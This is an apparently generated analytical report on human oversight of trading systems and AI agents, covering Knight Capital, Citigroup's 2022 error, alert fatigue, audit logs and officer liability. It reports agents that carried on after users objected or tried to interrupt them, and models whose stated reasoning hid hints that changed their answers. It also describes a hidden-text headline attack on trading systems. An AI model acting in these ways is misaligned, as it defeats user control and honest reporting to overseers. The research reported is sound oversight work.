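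At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Anyone who read the first one would have had 89 minutes to find the bad server before the fault did any damage. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

At the open, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. Their screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from.

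Knight's staff could have disconnected the router, but the firm had no guidance on when to do that. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point the team made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused them to start running Power Peg too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had traded more than 397 million shares. It held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute of trading.

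The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working $2 million limit would have triggered within about a second, faster than any person could have acted. But if the loss built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have avoided nearly 90% of it. Five minutes is realistic for someone who can see that the positions are wrong and doesn't have to find out why before acting.

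### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a UK bank holiday, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The table combines findings from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

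| Time | What happened | What the person saw | What the person could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader entered the basket | A value of −58,000,000, because a price feed had failed and the software used −1 as the price | Check the other fields, which showed the true value |
| 08:56 | A pop-up listed 711 warnings | The first 18 lines | Scroll down, or cancel everything; the trader overrode all the soft blocks in one action |
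| 08:56 | Hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders, and a final box asked for confirmation | A total of about $196 billion | Cancel; the trader clicked "OK" |
| 08:56:40 | An algorithm began to sell, and 284 alerts appeared within six seconds | The monitoring desk could see 284 very large orders, all from one trader | Phone the trader; the desk did not pass the alerts on |
| By about 09:01 | European shares fell by just over 4% | The monitoring desk saw the fall and took clients' questions about it | Check Citigroup's own orders; the desk rang other trading desks and read the news |
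| 09:07 | The trader opened a risk screen to check a colleague's booking | A bet of $800 million against the market, and growing, instead of the expected $1.075 billion in its favour | Go back to the order and cancel it, which took several attempts, until 09:10:30 |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emailed the first | Only 8 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, because its software had filtered out the rest | Nothing useful, as the order was already gone |

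The monitoring desk was covering for colleagues on leave and normally watched clients' orders, not those of Citigroup's own traders. Its cover began eight minutes before the order went out.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. Citigroup said it had identified and corrected the error "within minutes" (Fortune, 2022). That was true, as the algorithm traded for just under 14 minutes, but by then most of the harm to other investors had been done. Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* put the brief fall in the value of European shares at €300 billion and quoted a banker who blamed the other algorithms and automatic sell orders that the error had set off.

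The trader's intervention still prevented far larger sales. Automatic controls had already suspended 242 of the orders, but another 42, worth $24.6 billion, could have kept trading for the rest of the day. At least $23 billion of that was still unsold. Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so if a call from the monitoring desk had led the trader to cancel by 09:00, it would have prevented roughly three-quarters of the sales that took place.

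A basket-level hard block would have worked better than either. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have stopped the whole order. The London system had only a soft block on the basket's total, and that morning it could not display the total because of the missing price data.

People can also turn a harmless alert into a loss. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares between accounts, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring desk saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted orders for 2 million shares. It noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.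 The PRA found that the monitoring system neither linked the two orders nor ranked alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence.

### One real alert in a thousand

Staff who ignore alerts may be careless, but they may also have learned that almost all alerts are false. Suppose a firm sends one million orders a day and ten of them are bad. Its detector flags 99% of the bad orders and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It will then produce 9.9 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

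9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%.

Only about one alert in a thousand is real, even though a 1% false alarm rate sounds low. Good orders outnumber bad ones by 100,000 to one, so false alarms far outnumber real alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

The table compares that detector with two alternatives, allowing two minutes for each alert.

| Detector | Bad orders flagged | False alarms | Real alerts | Hours of review a day |
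|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% sensitivity, 1% false alarms | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 | 334 |
| Stricter threshold: 80% sensitivity, 0.01% false alarms | 8.0 | 100 | 1 in 14 | 3.6 |
| First detector, with a second equally good one checking its alerts | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 | 3.7 |

The less sensitive detector misses two bad orders a day, but one person can review everything it flags. If the same person used the first detector and could review only 5% of its alerts, they would find one bad order every two days. So the less sensitive detector is probably much safer in practice. Using two detectors in a row would be better still if their mistakes were unrelated, but two models that learned from the same data will often flag the same harmless orders.

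Grouping related alerts can also make a failing system easier to notice. A runaway system tends to produce many related alerts, so software can add them up and put the largest total first. Citigroup's 284 alerts at 08:56 were all real and all came from one basket. A single alert showing that one trader was selling $189 billion of shares would have been much harder to overlook. Knight's 97 emails also had one cause. Grouping doesn't help find a single manipulative order among a million, because that order produces one alert at most.

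### How well people check a model's work

In most experiments on oversight, a person sees a model's output for one case, such as a loan application, and accepts or overrides it. This task is slower than responding to a trading emergency.

The savings bank experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest to investment advice. Before any customer received advice, 27 bankers each assessed ten personal loans as possible investments, first without and then with an AI model's rating of the risk. The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the AI's in 70% of the 270 assessments. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so one side was right in every disagreement, and the figures imply that it was the banker about 45% of the time. The bankers caught some of the AI's errors but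 overrode about as many good recommendations. They had only the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, so they had little to add.

Loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender had more information to work with. An AI model recommended whether to lend and on what terms, and an officer then interviewed the applicant online for about half an hour before deciding. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. On average, the officers' changes raised profits. They helped most when the officers' notes mentioned details that are hard to put into a model, such as support from the borrower's family or the story behind a lawsuit. They helped less when the officer came from the borrower's home town. They also helped less at peak hours and on working days around national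 holidays, which the researchers treat as signs of fatigue. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show how often officers turned away good borrowers whom the AI had recommended.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, also found that people could improve on an algorithm. In their field experiment, loan evaluators and an algorithm together did better than either alone. Lu said in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections, and that evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. The best corrections came when the algorithm's stated reasons contradicted one another. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent.

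*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment in car lending, found that decisions by an algorithm led to 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than decisions by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, so the difference came from the harder ones. This casts doubt on firms' practice of automating easy cases and sending difficult ones to a person. That practice makes sense when a case is difficult because information is missing, since a person can ask for it, but if there are too many numbers to weigh, the person will probably do worse than the model.

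The evidence on automation bias is mixed. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs with the help of AI. Recruiters who had a very good AI tended to trust it too much and made worse choices as a result. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a randomised field experiment in college admissions and found that arbitrary differences in an algorithm's predictions hardly affected experts' decisions. Those experts did not defer to the algorithm, but they might also ignore it when it is right.

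Averages also hide large differences between reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and another in which some judges outperformed the algorithm while others did worse. A firm may therefore improve its overrides more by finding out which staff make good ones than by training everyone to be more sceptical.

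### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is harder to check than a loan model because it takes many steps, and a mistake in the third step may not show until the thirtieth. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's finished work will not reliably catch its errors, so people must supervise it while it runs. With a trading agent, people have the least time to check its work while it is running.

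*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives the most detailed count of who catches agents' errors, based on three physics experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. The lead agent caught 41% to 48% of all errors, although many of those were its own. Counting only errors made by others, the person often caught about as many as the lead agent did. Agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense. The trader at Citigroup found the error in a similar way, by seeing a position that made no sense.

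A person may notice an error and still be unable to stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined incidents in which agents harmed or failed their users. In 42 of them, the user tried to intervene and failed. The agent carried on, or did more of the same, after the user objected in 25 cases, and kept going after an attempt to interrupt it in 17. Incident collections leave out the times when an objection worked, so these numbers do not show how often agents ignore people. But they are a good reason to put the kill switch in the broker's systems, where it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

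Evidence from live AI trading is still limited. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent that proposed 119 revisions to itself. Of these, 63 went to people, who approved 57 and vetoed three, while newer proposals replaced the other three. The remaining 56 took effect automatically. Every veto came from a person, which suggests that people caught things the automatic checks did not. But three vetoes are too few to show whether they prevented losses or blocked good ideas. Approval also held the agent's nightly revisions until the next morning, a short delay for a change of strategy.

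### What helps people find errors

New information seems to help more than a second look at the same information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. For a trading desk, the equivalent would be a position report from the exchange or a call to the trader, since neither depends on the suspect software.

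Explanations help people catch some errors but hide others. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could spot mistakes in AI-assisted credit decisions, some caused by wrong data and others by flaws in the algorithm's logic. Listing the data the algorithm had used helped people challenge flawed logic but made wrong data harder to spot, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*, microloan evaluators made better decisions when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. The evaluators were doing their normal job, which may partly explain why they coped better with the detail than consumers did.

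*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers' training include cases in which the system is wrong, and that overriding the system not harm a reviewer's career. Even well-trained reviewers will examine few alerts closely if their bonuses depend on clearing 200 a day.

### How much time a person needs

Only an automatic limit is fast enough for a fault that can do serious damage within seconds, as Knight's did. Between about a minute and an hour, people can limit the damage from a large, persistent fault if they can see the total and are allowed to stop the system before they understand the fault. Knight had neither a good screen nor a rule for disconnecting. At Citigroup, a trader with a good screen cancelled an order three and a half minutes after first suspecting a problem, when most of it was still unsold. The market had already fallen by then, so stopping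 a system in time to protect the firm may not protect everyone else.

People who have half an hour or more for each decision can improve on the model if they can learn facts it doesn't have, as the Chinese loan officers did. They may still miss subtle errors in the model's calculations. The bankers who saw only the model's data did not improve on it, and more time might not have helped.

Nobody has measured well how often trained staff at a real trading desk would catch a fault among a normal day's alerts. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor watches another agent and must decide, before each irreversible action, whether to intervene. The supervisor loses marks both for letting a mistake through and for interrupting a run that would have succeeded. A trading firm could test its staff in the same way by replaying recorded trading days on their screens, with the usual number of alerts and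 a few hidden faults. It would record how long staff took to stop each fault, what the delay would have cost, and how often they stopped a system that was working properly. It could then run the same days with an automatic stop at a fixed loss and compare the results.

Such a test needs more faults than one firm is likely to produce quickly. Distinguishing a desk that catches 60% of faults from one that catches 80% takes about 80 faults in each group, or 160 in all. One firm that hid a fault every week would need three years, while ten firms could finish in about four months. The results would probably overstate how well staff normally perform, because people who find something every few weeks stay more alert than people who may wait ten years for a real failure. A firm could keep its staff alert by continuing to hide faults after the test.

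## Can a decision log show why a system acted?

After a failure, an investigator wants to know what happened, who or what decided on it, and why. Citigroup's order records could show that one trader sent hundreds of enormous sell orders, but not that a typing mistake caused them. The investigator could at least ask the trader why. An AI system will also give a reason when asked, usually a fluent one, but that reason may have little to do with what produced the order.

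### What existing records contain

In the EU, firms report their trades to regulators under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016), known as RTS 22. Each report has a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision (field 57) and another for the person or algorithm responsible for execution (field 59). When the fund in the earlier example buys its 200,000 shares, the forecasting model and the algorithm that splits up the order would have separate codes. According to ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025), a companion standard, RTS 24, covers the order data that exchanges must keep. This data includes orders that never trade.

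Each algorithm's identifier must be unique to a set of code or a trading strategy. A firm that changes one number in a model's settings may therefore keep the same identifier, and the report won't show the change. If a person and an algorithm both take part in execution, the firm names whichever it considers primarily responsible, using criteria it chose in advance. A trader who adjusts an algorithm's timing may therefore not appear in the report.

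High-frequency firms keep a more detailed record. The UK version, in the FCA's *ANNEX II Content and format of order records*, has 28 fields just for the decision to deal, and its time format goes down to a millionth of a second. It has one free-text field, for the client's instructions, and no field for the firm's own reasons.

American records also focus on the order. The exchanges and FINRA run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders for US shares and options from the broker to the trade. Brokers and investment advisers must also keep their own records. The rule for advisers was written when people made every recommendation, and it still requires the order record to identify the person who made it.

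| Record | Who or what decided | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| EU order and transaction records | A code for the person or algorithm | Five years |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | The broker and the customer's account | Three years, down from six |
| US broker's order tickets (Rule 17a-4) | The employee responsible for the account, and whoever took or entered the order | Three years; six for some ledgers |
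| US adviser's order records (Rule 204-2) | The people who recommended and placed the order | Five years |

The SEC has twice shortened the retention period for audit trail data. In September 2025 it let the operators delete data after five years instead of six and move data older than three years to cheaper storage, according to its *Reducing the Operating Costs of the Consolidated Audit Trail*. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the SEC let them delete everything older than three years. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reported that the SEC expected the March changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year against the 2025 budget. In FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*, Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation,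 predicted "death by a thousand cuts".

The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) also cuts the number of fields in UK transaction reports from 65 to 52, starting in April 2028. Exchanges that report trades for overseas firms will no longer have to identify the person who made a decision. They will enter a code showing only that a person made it, but if an algorithm made the decision, they must still identify the algorithm. The FCA thinks collecting these personal details may discourage foreign firms from trading in the UK, and plans to ask the firm for a name when it needs one.

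### A specimen log

A log for an AI agent has to hold much more than an order record does. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list ten kinds of evidence that a reviewer would need. They found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The example below draws on their list and on FINRA's logging suggestions.

Suppose an agent manages a $300 million fund. The fund holds 312,000 shares in a retailer worth $50 each, which make up 5.2% of its assets. On 14 October 2026 the agent sells 12,000 of them.

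| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Order | Sell 12,000 shares at $49.80 or better; sent at 10:02:19 |
| Inputs and their times | News story, "Retailer loses main supplier", received 10:02:11, first published 9 August 2025; share price of $50.00 and holding of 5.2%, both at 10:02:12 |
| Memory read | None |
| Model version and settings | Supplier's version of 12 October; randomness setting 0.7 |
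| Prompt | Standing instructions, version 14, stored in full; they include "keep each holding close to 5%" |
| Tools called | News search, portfolio lookup, order entry, with the full response from each |
| Output | "Sell 12,000. The loss of its main supplier threatens profits. Confidence 90%." |
| Limits checked | Value of $600,000 against a hard block at $1 million: passed. Price within 2% of the last trade: passed |
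| Human approval | None for this order; the head of the desk authorised orders of up to $1 million on 1 October |
| Changes since the last full test | Supplier updated the model on 12 October; no test recorded |
| Outside confirmation | Broker reports 12,000 shares sold at an average of $49.90 |

The input field should hold the exact text the system received, not only what a person would see on a screen. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used hidden text and look-alike letters to alter headlines on a single day. This cut trading systems' annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average. A log that kept only the headlines as they appeared on screen would not have shown the cause.

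The log includes a memory field because an agent can store a belief and act on it much later. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a false headline enters an agent's memory and the agent is still buying because of it four days later. A log of only the inputs from the day of the later order would not contain the headline.

An investigator could learn a good deal from the specimen. The story was 14 months old, and none of the recorded checks covered the age of news. Nobody approved the order, and eight seconds would hardly have been enough for anyone to read the story. The head of the desk had authorised orders of this size, but the supplier had since changed the model, and the firm had recorded no test of the new version. The broker's report confirms the sale independently of the agent.

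The investigator could not yet tell why the agent sold, because the log fits three explanations. The output gives the supplier story as the reason, but the sale leaves the fund with 300,000 shares, worth exactly 5% of its assets. The agent may have been following its standing instructions and mentioned the story because it sounded like a good reason. It may also have reacted to the story and then used the 5% target to decide how much to sell. The update two days earlier could also have affected the decision.

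### Changes and warnings at Two Sigma

An order record can be accurate in every field even when the model behind it has been wrong for months. This seems to have happened at Two Sigma, a New York fund manager that trades on forecasts from computer models. Its employees knew of weaknesses in some models by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023, according to the SEC announcement in Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities*. The firm also failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. It repaid clients $165 million and, in January 2025, agreed to pay $90 million in penalties in a settlement that also covered a breach of whistleblower rules.

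The SEC sued the employee, a model developer, that September. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the developer secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The models were supposed to make their own forecasts, but the changes made them largely copy those of other Two Sigma models. The SEC alleges this earned the developer millions of dollars in extra pay and led the firm to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended. A system that combines forecasts can easily make this mistake, because it will count one forecast three times if two other models copy it.

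Each trade could have looked normal, with the right time, price and model code, so an investigator would have needed the history of the models' settings. A firm can keep that history with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. Every night, the firm compares the fingerprint of each running model with that of the approved version. If they differ and nobody has approved a change, someone outside the development team gets an alert. The developer's alleged scheme lasted 21 months, and this check could have exposed it within a day if the fingerprint covered the settings as well as the code.

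The log also needs protection from the people it records. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) recounts the indictment's allegation that, after Two Sigma discovered the changes, the developer made more to hide the earlier ones. To make this harder, the firm can include in each entry the fingerprint of the entry before it. Editing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every entry, so the firm should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party each day. None of this prevents someone from making a false entry.

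Warnings also need a log, showing who raised each one, who received it, what they decided and the deadline for fixing the problem. Two Sigma took 53 months, from March 2019 to August 2023, to act on a known problem. If a log had automatically sent any warning older than 90 days to the board, the directors would have known about the problem and had to decide whether to act. The drawback is that a written warning is strong evidence against a firm that does nothing, so some managers will prefer to discuss problems by phone.

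Retention periods matter in slow cases like this one. If the three-year limit on audit trail data had applied when the SEC sued the developer in September 2025, data from the first ten months of the alleged scheme could already have been deleted. The five-year period for advisers runs from the end of the financial year, so the retention period for a required record from March 2019 could have expired at the end of 2024, weeks before Two Sigma settled. A firm under investigation must preserve the records it has, but some may already be gone if the investigation starts late. It would be sensible to keep records of model changes and warnings while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

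### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is honest by adding a hint that might change its answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with various hints, such as a suggestion that someone favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, the best model mentioned it in 89.9% of cases and the worst in 39.7%. Tests in 2025 had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

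A firm therefore can't assume much about its model's reasoning until it has tested the model. Hints that appealed to someone else's opinion went unmentioned nearly half the time, which is a concern for investment advice. If a customer remarks that technology shares always go up, a model might recommend a technology fund because of that remark but give the industry's growth prospects as the reason.

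A log that holds only a model's final answer would lose much of the evidence. Young searched for words that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of the working, so a firm may have to negotiate for the full text.

These figures come from exam questions, and the rate for trading decisions could be higher or lower. The figures also depend on the scoring method. Young reports that three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

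A model's stated reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). At other times it can be "performative", meaning that the model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing. A model that has to work out in writing how many shares to sell to bring a holding down to 5% probably leaves a better record than one that adds a paragraph about a company's prospects. But written calculations can also mislead. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes cases in which models corrected a mistake internally but not in the written version, so an investigator could blame an order on a wrong figure that had no effect on it.

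The reasons in a log can also be genuine but leave out what matters most. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that a model strongly favoured pairs of shares that tend to rise and fall together, and justified each share separately. Someone reading the log one order at a time might find every justification convincing and not notice that the fund had taken much the same risk twice.

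Ren and colleagues suggest treating an agent's explanation as auditors treat a statement by management, which is the weakest form of evidence they accept. Records from the firm's own systems rank higher, and confirmation from an exchange or broker ranks highest. In the specimen, "Confidence 90%" is very weak evidence unless the firm has checked how often the agent was right when it gave that figure before.

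### Running the decision again

A firm can learn more about the October sale by rerunning the decision with the same model version, prompt and settings, using the stored inputs and tool responses instead of live ones. It then changes one thing and checks whether the decision changes. *Position* (2026) describes a version of this test that starts from the factor identified as decisive in the model's output, which here was the news story.

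Agents built on language models can make different decisions on identical inputs, as Ren and colleagues note, so one repeat proves little. The firm could instead run each version of the decision 100 times and count the sales.

| Sales in 100 runs | With the old news story | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model | 92 | 31 |
| Previous version | 35 | 30 |

The story made the updated model about three times as likely to sell, so the agent's stated reason was at least partly right. But the model also sold in 31 runs without the story, presumably because the holding was above 5%. If the story never prevents a sale, the share of sales that would not have happened without it is

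(92 − 31) ÷ 92 ≈ 66%.

So the chance that the agent would have sold that morning anyway is roughly one in three. Each count could easily be off by several points because each cell had only 100 runs.

The previous version hardly reacted to the story, so the supplier's update had made the model sensitive to old news. The investigator can see this without knowing how the model works internally, and can then ask who should have tested the update, why the limits included no check on the age of news, and whether the head of the desk knew that the model had changed since it was authorised.

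A firm that can show what its model tends to do in a given situation, and what it did to find out beforehand, gives a regulator much of what it needs. For many models, this may be the fullest explanation a firm can honestly offer. It is also the best reply to the complaint that nobody can be accountable for a system they can't explain. People also give mistaken accounts of their own decisions, and regulators have long judged traders largely on what they knew and did.

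The reply depends on the firm being able to repeat the decision. If the supplier has withdrawn the previous version of the model, the firm can't do this, and it can't fill in the bottom row of the table. A firm that rents a model should therefore insist that the supplier keep old versions available, ideally for as long as the firm must keep its order records.

Using a newer model instead can give a false result, because its training data may include what happened next. Ren and colleagues describe a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when given companies' earnings calls from 2019. A model trained in 2027 might likewise decline to sell the retailer's shares because its training data showed that they had recovered.

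Failures in teams of agents are even harder to investigate. In one set of tests that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Replaying a run with one step changed at a time can help, but testing each step of a 200-step run 100 times would take 20,000 replays. Investigators would have to choose which steps to test first, and the log is their main guide.

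### What a fuller log costs

Storage is probably the smallest cost. If each entry takes up 200 kilobytes and an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, the log grows by 500 gigabytes over 250 trading days. Five years of entries would take up 2.5 terabytes and cost about $50 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. A high-frequency firm would need far more space, but it could save one copy of the market data for all entries to refer to.

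Standardising, checking and reporting records costs much more. UK firms spend about £493 million a year on transaction reporting, and the FCA expects its changes to cut this to about £385 million. ESMA (2026) has proposed replacing overlapping EU reports with a "report once" system, which could be in place by the second half of 2031 and eventually save up to €1 billion a year, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*. These figures are a good reason not to make firms send regulators a full AI log for every trade. A regulator could instead require firms to keep the log, and ask for it only when something goes wrong. Adding the model version to the standard report would be a much smaller change and would let a regulator see at once which trades came after an update.

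Privacy is a bigger problem for advice than for trading. The log of a conversation with the 61-year-old customer would include her salary, her retirement date and perhaps the loan to her son. The firm can keep these details in a separate store with restricted access and put only a reference number in the log. But EU data protection law forbids firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and once the firm has deleted the details, it can't replay the recommendation. It therefore makes sense to run the important tests on personal advice before the data are deleted, instead of waiting for a complaint.

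Trading firms worry more about their secrets, since a log of prompts, inputs and settings could help a competitor copy a strategy. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, proposed rules that would have let it inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly, partly because a leak could expose their strategies, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020. As a compromise, a firm can keep the full log on its own premises and send the regulator only the daily fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the strategy. If the regulator later inspects the log, it can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the entries since it was sent.

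## Does personal liability reduce risk, or only supply someone to blame?

Once investigators know what went wrong and who might have prevented it, a regulator can punish the firm, a named person or both. Because punishing a person doesn't undo the loss, it is useful mainly if the threat of punishment makes another failure less likely. A simple economic model shows when that should happen.

### Why a firm may skip a worthwhile precaution

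Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a trading firm can test each update to a model on a year of recorded market data. The tests cost c a year. The yearly chance of a serious failure is p without the tests and p′ with them. A failure causes a total loss of L, and the firm bears a share s of it, while customers and other investors bear the rest. A firm that considers only its own money will pay for the tests if

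s(p − p′)L > c.

Suppose a firm faces a 2% chance each year of a £100 million loss, and tests costing £0.6 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. The tests would reduce the expected loss to society by £1 million a year, which is more than they cost. But if the firm bears only half of any loss, they save it £0.5 million a year, so it skips them. It would pay for them only if it bore more than 60% of the loss.

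In trading, a firm's share can easily be lower than that. Investors who sold European stocks during Citigroup's error in 2022 got up to 4% less than they would have a few minutes earlier, and most of them probably had no practical way to recover the difference. Limited liability also reduces the share, because the owners of a firm with £30 million of capital can't lose more than £30 million.

### What a penalty on the officer adds

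Now suppose that one officer decides whether to run the tests and receives a bonus of 2% of the firm's profit. The tests cost the firm £0.1 million more than they save it, so they reduce the officer's expected bonus by £2,000. After a failure, the regulator punishes the officer with probability q, and the punishment costs the officer F in fines and lost earnings. The officer will run the tests if

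(p − p′)qF > £2,000.

Since the tests reduce the chance of failure by one percentage point, the officer's expected penalty after a failure, qF, must exceed £200,000. A 10% chance of a punishment that costs the officer £2.5 million would be enough. To change the firm's own decision, the regulator would have to add £10 million to the firm's expected loss from a failure. The officer's penalty can be much smaller because the officer bears only 2% of the cost of testing. This is probably the best economic argument for personal liability.

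The argument fails if the officer can't change p. The board may have refused to pay for the tests, or the model may belong to a supplier that doesn't allow them. The chance of failure then stays at 2% however careful the officer is, and their expected penalty is 2% of £250,000, or £5,000 a year. They might ask for £5,000 more in pay, or resign and leave the post to someone who worries less. They might also collect emails and legal opinions that would look good in an investigation, which could reduce q but not p.

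Very large penalties instead make officers too cautious. Suppose a second round of tests costs £0.2 million and reduces the chance of failure from 1% to 0.9%, preventing only £0.1 million of expected losses. An officer will still order the tests if qF is above £3 million, because the firm pays most of the bill. The same officer might refuse to deploy a model that would have saved clients money.

The UK's reasonable-steps standard reduces both problems. A careful officer pays nothing even if the system fails, so running the tests removes the whole expected penalty instead of half of it. The smallest effective value of qF therefore falls from £200,000 to £100,000. But this works only if the regulator can distinguish real care from extensive paperwork.

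### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person blamed in this way protects the technology's reputation at the expense of their own.

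One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

The trading equivalent might be a junior employee who has time to review only 240 of the 10,000 alerts a detector produces each day. Calling this human oversight gives the firm someone to blame for the unread alerts but hardly changes the chance of failure, and may even increase it. If the firm expects a smaller fine because it has a named overseer, its share of the loss might fall from 65% to 55%, and in the example above it would stop paying for the tests.

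The usual reply is that authority and resources must come with the duty. An officer who can refuse an update, hire testers and stop a system without permission can change p. Before appointing anyone, a firm could ask what the previous officer was able to refuse and whether they ever refused anything. If the board overrules the officer, the record should show that the board made the decision. This reply works much better for a chief operating officer than for whoever is on the monitoring desk that day.

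AI makes it harder to prove that an officer had real control. In July 2026 the Mills Review examined AI in retail finance for the FCA. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), none of the review's respondents wanted a different model of accountability. But the review warned of strain on the current model where AI acts within set limits and people monitor it, because firms will find it hard to show that anyone had "meaningful human control". An officer could then know exactly what they are responsible for and still struggle to prove that they took reasonable steps.

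### The fine on TSB's technology chief

In April 2018, TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, moved its services to a new computer platform. The bank's website, app, telephone service and branches all had serious problems, which TSB did not fully resolve until December. The two UK regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later, one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

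TSB had hired SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's parent, to build and run the platform. Abarca was the senior manager responsible for that relationship. About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. The PRA found that the letter consisted partly of good intentions and expectations. The letter was based on confirmations from SABIS's suppliers, some of which contained caveats. Abarca assured the board in a single paragraph that TSB could rely on the letter, but the board's papers did not include the letter itself. He also didn't have TSB formally reassess SABIS after some services that had moved early ran into trouble.

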